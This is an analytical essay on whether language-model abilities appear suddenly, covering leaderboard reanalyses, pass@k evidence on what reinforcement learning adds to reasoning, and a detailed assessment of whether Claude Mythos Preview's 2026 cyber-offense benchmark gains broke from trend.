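If thresholds were common and occurred at the same size in every model, they should be visible in large collections of public results. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 reanalysis in which Sun and Wang looked for them on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. It covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones, including the most difficult problems from MATH. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition with model size that Wei and colleagues had described. Scores changed gradually and sometimes went up and down. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones.

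This is strong evidence against a universal model size at which an ability appears. It is weaker evidence against thresholds in individual models, because Sun and Wang used generalized additive mixed models, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to the data, so a sudden step would appear as a slope. The leaderboard also combines models with very different training data. Suppose every model family jumps from 25% to 65% on some benchmark, but at sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. The average would rise by a steady 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, with no visible jump.

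The work on biographies predicts such a spread, because the critical size depends on how much domain data a model received. Sun and Wang found significant gaps between models with only pretraining and models with post-training, which is consistent with an offset from the extra training. But they found no significant difference among fine-tuning, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), a later study of the same leaderboard, looked at the best scores instead of the average. It estimated the highest accuracy models could reach on each task, then tested newer models, including several that well-known laboratories released near the end of 2025. The limits held reliably on every task except the hardest MATH problems, where several of the newer models were notable outliers. Mathematics is a common target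 of specialized training, so these exceptions are consistent with an offset from such training. However, the scores come from finished models, so they are not evidence of a jump.

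## Reinforcement learning: new ability or more reliable success

Developers now do much of their specialized training with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose results a program can check. Scores often rise steeply during this training. The model may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it used to manage only occasionally.

### The training loop

In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16. A checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

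advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the loop repeats.

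If all 16 attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 625 will contain a success. This dependence on existing success is the main reason to doubt that RL can create an ability from nothing.

### Success within k attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, helps to distinguish the two kinds of gain. For a single task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability p,

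pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If training raises p, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, from 1% to 60%, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises only from about 92% to nearly 100%. The model could already solve the task and now needs fewer attempts. If p starts at 0.001%, the gain at one attempt is almost the same, but pass@256 rises from 0.3% to nearly 100%.

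On any single task, a higher success rate p means a higher pass@k at every k. Across a benchmark, however, average pass@1 can rise while average pass@k falls at large k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

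1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success. When k equals n, a single lucky attempt counts as much as a hundred solid ones, so the far end of a pass@k curve is its noisiest part. On a 30-problem test such as AIME 2024, one such attempt adds 3.3 points.

### Base models that catch up

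Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics they used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also tested models trained to write code or to solve mathematics problems that include pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems from the Minerva paper, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

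Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
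| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, most of the gain at one attempt came in the first 150 steps. The remaining 300 steps raised the score by 3.2 points at one attempt and lowered it by 4.4 points at 256 attempts.

The loss at large k did not appear in every run. Yue and colleagues tried five other RL algorithms, and models trained with three of them beat the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems, though by at most 0.6 points. Their evidence that RL failed to widen the range of solvable problems is therefore stronger than their evidence that it narrows the range.

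The lists of solved problems support the same reading. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved. In one block of coding problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL-trained model solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results in mathematics, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. It had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. Guessing is a much smaller concern for code because code has to pass every test.

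Later experiments found similar patterns. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), RL raised one model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the RL-trained one 61.4%. A hybrid that used the RL-trained model's choices at a few points in the base model's text scored 19.0% with one attempt and 67.5% with 256, so most of the gain in reliability was possible without the loss of variety that can come with RL.

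*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterward. The model gave those wrong answers when it always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, the model before RL solved each of the 29 problems within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%.

### Training that widens the range

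One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if its answer and reasoning were both correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

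Their judge was another language model, with 8 billion parameters, and its mistakes matter more when k is large. If it wrongly accepts 1% of faulty solutions, a model that reaches the right answer to a problem through faulty reasoning 100 times has a 63% chance of getting credit for at least one of those solutions. The hand-checked sample of Yue and colleagues is more reliable but far smaller.

Other researchers responded by changing the training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, in which researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and reported new solution strategies. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL researchers acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

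*CurveRL* (2026) changes how much weight each training problem gets. Across two small models and five mathematics benchmarks, it beat the base model in nine of ten comparisons at k up to 1,024, while standard GRPO's results worsened relative to the base model at large k. Gains at large k can be small. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) controls the order of the training problems. One model's pass@256 on MATH500 rose from 95.4% to 96.2%, a gain of four problems out of 500.

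The length of training can also affect the result. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tracked a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, puzzles and code. Success at the largest k fell sharply during the first 160 steps, then rose slowly along with pass@1. A comparison at step 160 would therefore have measured success at the largest k near its lowest point. In the model that Yue and colleagues trained, however, success at 256 attempts kept falling through step 450.

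*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes from a single training run of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a competitive programming benchmark.

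A gain at 1,024 attempts still doesn't prove that the model has a new ability. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@k can rise or fall in a simplified setting where RL only changes how often the model chooses each existing strategy.

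They also compared the strategies used in 16 attempts per question before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the base model's 16. On one coding question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used a faster binary search. Strategies missing from the base model's attempts may not be new, because a strategy it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

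Researchers can study this question more closely in chess, where they can measure the probability of each correct move. In the chess experiments of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, when puzzles were easy, RL mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made common the correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong ones. These effects partly offset each other, and pass@16 stayed almost flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

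### From zero success to mastery

The strongest evidence for a new ability comes from tasks that the starting model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming problems called DELTA, part of which is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots that carry strips of colored tape. They invented a text language for the game's machines and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In the main experiment, a program had to accept every tape that contained a given color sequence and reject all others.

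Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. After RL on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles.

The result depended on the reward. When Sun and colleagues rewarded the model only for programs that passed every test, it never improved, because it had no successes to learn from. They then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no fully correct programs, so they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the training puzzles, but then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

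Sun and colleagues call this sudden rise grokking, a term for abrupt generalization after long training. They also saw it in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. Easier puzzles could replace partial credit only if they were closely related to the target puzzles. Practice at recognizing color patterns led to mastery, but practice at reading colors as binary numbers, which was about as difficult, did not. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit failed too, and the success rate stayed at zero.

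Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, but its success rate may not have been exactly zero. A true average rate of 1 in 100,000 could also produce 12,800 failures and no successes. For practical purposes, though, a model that needs 100,000 attempts per puzzle lacks the ability, and training with the all-or-nothing reward could not have found successes that rare in a run of ordinary length.

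### How steady progress can look like a plateau

A long plateau followed by a leap does not require a sudden change inside the model. Suppose that every 100 steps of training multiply the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by ten:

| Step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 200 | 1% | 92% |
| 300 | 9% | nearly 100% |
| 400 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 91% | nearly 100% |

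An ordinary chart of pass@1 seems to show no change for 200 steps before the ability appears, but the log-odds of success rise linearly throughout. Pass@256 rises about 200 steps before pass@1, so it would give an early warning.

RL may produce even sharper curves, because a model that succeeds more often has more successes to learn from. Each DELTA training step used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would succeed about once every 13 steps, and at 1%, about eight times per step.

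Sun and colleagues plotted success as a percentage, on which growth from 0.01% to 0.1% is invisible. The leap in pass@1 is real, but nobody has shown that it would still look sudden on a finer scale. Partial credit is also a continuous metric, but it gave little warning because it had leveled off before the leap.

A sudden jump in success rate during training doesn't prove that an ability is new, either. Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and it could already write some of these before training. It needed no partial credit this time, but its success rate still stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%.

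### Performance against RL compute

Many RL runs show no such leap. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its average success rate on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best training method tested, B was about 2, which means the model has made 6% of its gain at a quarter of C_mid, 20% at half, 80% at twice and 94% at four times C_mid. Most of the gain therefore occurs within this 16-fold range of compute.

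Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its course up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

The forecast holds only for a fixed model, dataset and training method. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling in one comparison rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress. Because the curve is an average, it could also hide sudden gains on single problems. No one could have fitted it to the DELTA plateau in time to predict what followed.

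More recent work suggests that the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Cheng and colleagues found that the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. When they extended training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run that included code followed the S-shaped curve and leveled off. Forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning.

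The choice of score matters here too. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studied RL outside language models, found that average reward per episode did not rise smoothly with compute, but an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, did. The rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute and allowed forecasts up to a hundred times beyond the data.

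There is little public evidence of this kind from frontier models. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Training scores cannot show whether the model solved problems it could not solve before RL. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that most studies of the question use models with at most 32 billion parameters. The 2026 comparisons of pass@k described here used models no larger than 14 billion.

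### What a single attempt cannot show

Most of the measured gains in mathematics look like more reliable success, since the base models could solve nearly the same problems with more tries. The gain on BoxNet is less clear, because the base model had already solved a third of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts. The Manufactoria result is the strongest evidence of a new ability, and it required partial credit or practice on related puzzles. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise suggests that RL improves what a model can already do and may produce new behavior on tasks near the limit of its ability.

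Testing a model with one attempt per question cannot show whether RL gave it a new ability or made it succeed more reliably. Suppose one model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 200 questions and another can't solve any of them. Both will most likely score zero. If RL then raises both to 60% at one attempt, their scores will match both before and after training, even though the first model became more reliable and the second gained an ability. Giving each model 1,024 attempts per question before training would reveal the difference, because the first would solve about 64% of the questions and the second still none.

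More reliable success on short tasks can also amount to a new ability on long ones. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so even pass@256 would be close to zero. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the whole task 36% of the time. RL has only made the model more reliable at each step, because it could already get a step right within two attempts 75% of the time.

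Sun and colleagues found something similar when they tested combinations of skills. They trained the model only on bouncing-ball programs with one complication each, such as a moving container or gravity, then tested it on pairs of complications. Its success rate on several of these pairs rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. It still failed almost completely on special cases that called for a different kind of solution.

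## Cyber capability in 2026 against the general trend

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it kept from general release because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Researchers disagree about whether Mythos broke from the trend in cyber ability and, if so, whether specialized training was the cause.

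### How the ECI works

Epoch AI estimates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability, from many benchmarks. A plain average would mislead, because developers report different benchmarks and some are much harder than others. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from exam design that puts the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. In a standard version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

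score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply the score rises. Fitting the index means finding the values of all three that best reproduce every known score. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one with 160 scores 88%, one with 170 scores 98% and one with 180 scores 99.8%. Raising ability from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points to the score, but raising it from 170 to 180 adds less than two. A benchmark that is easy for most models is therefore a poor measure of the strongest ones.

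Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to produce the Cyber-ECI. Some are puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Others are simulated company networks or collections of real software bugs that developers have since fixed. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack, and only one focuses explicitly on defense.

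### Seven months ahead of the cyber trend

Cyber-ECI scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

A lead of 7 months in April means that the trend line would not reach Mythos's score until about November 2026. No model on the trend had scored that high yet, so the estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. The same kind of extrapolation produced widely varying estimates of Minerva's lead on MATH. The intervals for Mythos and GPT-5.5 also overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the size of Mythos's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than it appears from the central estimates.

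### What moves the estimate

Anthropic had two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint and a stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. Epoch found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some observers saw no difference between the two companies' models.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested both versions on two simulated networks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the early version as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The early version completed a 32-step attack on a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the other network, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of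 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint's advantage doesn't rest on the corporate network alone, because no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Benchmark saturation also hid differences between models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a 100% success rate on 35 challenges from Cybench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became visible only when researchers released harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

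Some benchmarks contain tasks that nobody could solve, because a description is faulty or a bug does not permit the required attack. Epoch therefore has to assume a highest possible score. For ExploitGym it chose 65%, and it found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The choice matters more when scores are close to the ceiling. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software bugs, Mythos Preview scored 83%, and Epoch uses 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If the ceiling is c, the formula makes ability proportional to ln(s / (c − s)) for a score s, apart from a constant. The gap between the two models then depends on c as follows:

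| Assumed ceiling | Gap between the models, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.54 |
| 95% | 0.67 |
| 85% | 1.82 |

Epoch chose 95% but suspects this is still too high. With a ceiling of 85%, the same two scores would imply a gap almost three times as large.

The index also combines scores that are not fully comparable. Developers reported many of them, and the number of attempts per task ranges from one to 16. A more serious problem may affect SCONE-bench, a test of stealing simulated funds from smart contracts, the programs that manage money on a blockchain. Epoch lists it as one of four benchmarks behind much of Mythos's lead and describes it as a set of 405 contracts. But Mythos's score of 100% comes from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), where the model exploited every vulnerability tested in an updated set of only 12 contracts. If Epoch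 compared that result with earlier models' scores on all 405, part of the lead reflects a change of test. Other choices probably lowered the estimate, such as leaving out the Cooling Tower successes because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

The lead in months is the model's height above the line divided by the line's slope, so a line that is too shallow exaggerates the lead. A line drawn from early 2025 is too shallow for 2026 if progress had already sped up by late 2025. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6 as a notable jump too, and Anthropic released that model only two months before announcing Mythos. The line is probably out of date if successive models land above it.

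### A trend that kept getting steeper

AISI tracks cyber capability by time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any one model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

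Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both above the trend, but AISI's tests were too easy to show how far above it they were or which was ahead. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited them to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

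In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) takes the opposite view, telling a US House subcommittee that the new models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. He cited SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score would reach 87% a year later. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93%, only slightly above the forecast. But a model that scores 93% fails about half as often as one that scores 87%, and the benchmark does not measure hacking. Meserole also cited a rising count of newly found vulnerabilities, but that is evidence about finding weaknesses, while the case for a break from the trend rests mainly on exploiting them.

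### Partial credit for an attack

The scoring rule could explain some of Mythos's leap in hacking ability, an argument the blogger Scott Alexander makes in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*. Alexander points out that Cybench scores rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, so the ability did not appear suddenly.

ExploitGym shows how large the effect could be. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model gets credit only for a complete exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157, a tenfold increase. If every exploit required four independent steps of equal difficulty, a rise in the success rate per step from 36% to 65%, less than a doubling, would be enough to produce that increase.

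ExploitBench provides a more direct test because it gives partial credit. It divides exploit development into 16 abilities that a program can check one by one, and tests models on 41 fixed vulnerabilities in a browser component. All the models could at least trigger the bugs, and those since Opus 4.6 got somewhat further. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one managed it twice with proprietary software that guided its work. Earlier models had therefore made progress that an all-or-nothing score would have missed. Mythos still led under partial credit, and was the only model that could reliably get past a barrier in the middle of the scale, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues call a "capability cliff".

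Tests can also exaggerate a leap when their tasks share weaknesses, because a model that learns to exploit one weakness can succeed on many supposedly separate tasks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. According to the system card, however, almost every successful run in a version of this test relied on the same two bugs, even when the model started from a different one. With those bugs removed, Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

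### Mythos and the general trend

A cyber lead is evidence of a specialized gain only if it exceeds the model's general lead. Anthropic measured general ability with its own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models over time. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the later line began.

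The upper figure is fragile. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) lists the slopes behind it as 15.7 points a year before Opus 4.6 and 67.4 afterward. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos is the only new model on the later line, so that line's slope depends on one score and the two months between announcements. If Anthropic had announced Mythos two months later with the same score, the slope would have been about half as steep.

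The distance above the earlier trend line is a steadier measure. A reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a later figure from Anthropic that puts Mythos about 5.8 points above that line. At 15.7 points a year, this is a general lead of about four and a half months, which is within the 3-to-13-month interval for its cyber lead. Most of the cyber lead could therefore have come from general improvement. The two leads were measured on different benchmarks and against different groups of models, so subtracting one from the other would only roughly estimate the part specific to cyber.

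Anthropic also warns that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered the model's score. The writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the scores to Epoch's public scale. By his account, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and Mythos moved narrowly ahead, so Anthropic caught up while the industry as a whole did not accelerate. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that at least one of Naam's converted scores does not match the public figure. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but thinks Claude models should be judged against earlier Claude models, which would make Mythos a break from trend.

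If Naam is right, the case for a gain specific to cyber is stronger. Mythos would have been close to the industry's trend in general ability but about seven months ahead of it in exploit development. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a similar conclusion from the model's uneven results. He points out that Mythos was no better at biology than its predecessor and calls it "tuned to particular things".

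Mowshowitz gives more weight to size. Mythos is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and he argues that its size and the passage of time together account for its general score. On his view, Mythos is above the trend over time but could be on the trend relative to training compute. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced within days of Mythos, was back on the earlier trend. This fits the idea that the larger model was exceptional and Anthropic's overall pace had not changed, but one model is weak evidence. Anthropic has not published the training compute of either model, though Greenblatt guesses that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP.

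### Finding weaknesses and the effect of spending

Project Glasswing's chart of vulnerability discovery shows that disclosures of serious vulnerabilities among 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In June they reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, by Epoch AI's calculation.

The organizations were also searching much harder. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI began a similar effort called Daybreak. Carlini and colleagues searched the operating system OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 and found several dozen problems. At that price, $100 million would pay for more than five million searches. An older model with the same budget might also have produced a large spike.

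There is some evidence that older models could find many of these weaknesses. The startup AISLE says small open models recognized several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos found one more vulnerability, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. This could mean the earlier tools were just as good, or only that curl had few weaknesses left to find.

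A fixed number of attempts gives a fairer comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run on a scale of 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, and Mythos caused 595. The older models each reached grade 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos reached grade 5, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Mythos therefore caused a little more than twice as many low-grade crashes, but its advantage at the top of the scale was much larger. Even this comparison doesn't hold spending fixed, because one model may do far more work than another in a single run.

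Epoch concludes that exploit development clearly leaped but that the gain in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is uncertain. Mythos's main advantage in finding them may be fewer false positives, since a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected vulnerability is real. This could matter a great deal in practice because specialists then spend less time on each report.

### Did Anthropic train for it?

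Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They describe the abilities as a byproduct of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and argue that the same improvements that make a model better at repairing vulnerabilities also make it better at exploiting them. Anthropic attributes the general gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, but has not published what those advances were.

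If the statement is accurate, there was no deliberate training in exploit development, but the pretraining data may still have included large amounts of security writing, and reinforcement learning on coding tasks may have included finding and fixing bugs. Heavy training on code is itself specialized training. Hernandez and colleagues found that data from related programming languages can replace a good deal of data in the target language, and skill at exploits could similarly come from coding practice that nobody had labeled as cybersecurity.

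If both checkpoints came from the same pretraining run, they were the same size, so size cannot explain why the April version did so much better. Something in the later training must have helped. It could have been cyber exercises, or more practice at coding or at staying on course through long tasks.

Outsiders can't separate these causes using scores alone. In a seven-month lead, five months might come from a larger model and two from coding practice, or one might come from size and six from training on security tasks. Results in other subjects narrow the possibilities, since a larger model should improve in many of them. But a larger gain in cyber than in other subjects doesn't prove that cyber training caused it, because some abilities respond more strongly than others to the same general improvement.

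The most direct test would compare a model with an otherwise identical copy given extra cyber training. OpenAI has a version called GPT-5.5-cyber, but Epoch's list includes only its result on CyberGym, which is close to saturation. A version for security professionals may also refuse fewer requests, so a higher score would not necessarily mean more skill. Giving all models the same fine-tuning removed the lead of newer models on MMLU and GSM8K, but doing so here would require control over the training of models whose weights the companies keep private.

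Anthropic could answer much of the question by disclosing how much security material it used at each stage of training and how the model's scores changed. Retraining a smaller version without that material would be a stronger test. If the lead remained, the likely cause would be general ability or coding practice. If it disappeared, the security training would explain why the model scored above trend.

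### Models after Mythos

Epoch's index predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. The best available benchmark for comparing Mythos with later models is CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated operations from the security firm Irregular. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that results from different developers are comparable. The scores for Anthropic's models come from Epoch's list, and those for OpenAI's models come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

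| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, nearly matched Mythos Preview, and Astra scored twice as high. The benchmark has only ten scenarios, so small differences in the middle of the table are unreliable, but Astra's lead is large.

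Whether the trend line has caught up with Mythos Preview depends on how large the model's original lead was. Under Epoch's central estimate, the line reaches Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Astra passed that level on this benchmark in September. If Astra would also pass it on the full Cyber-ECI, the best models were still ahead of the old line under the central estimate, but not necessarily under the lowest one. Mythos would then look more like an early point on a steeper trend than an outlier.

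Irregular found a similar rise on FrontierCyber, which tests models against current software and devices with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, though neither solved any in the hardest category. The gains were also uneven across skills. On a set of shorter tasks, Astra's success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation was 100%, compared with Sol's 85%, but in evasion it was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

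Some high scores may partly reflect vulnerabilities that the models had encountered in training. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the IT company noze on OpenAI's published tables, reports that the model scored 100% on an exploit benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Memory is less likely to explain Irregular's results, because Astra found and exploited several previously unreported vulnerabilities.

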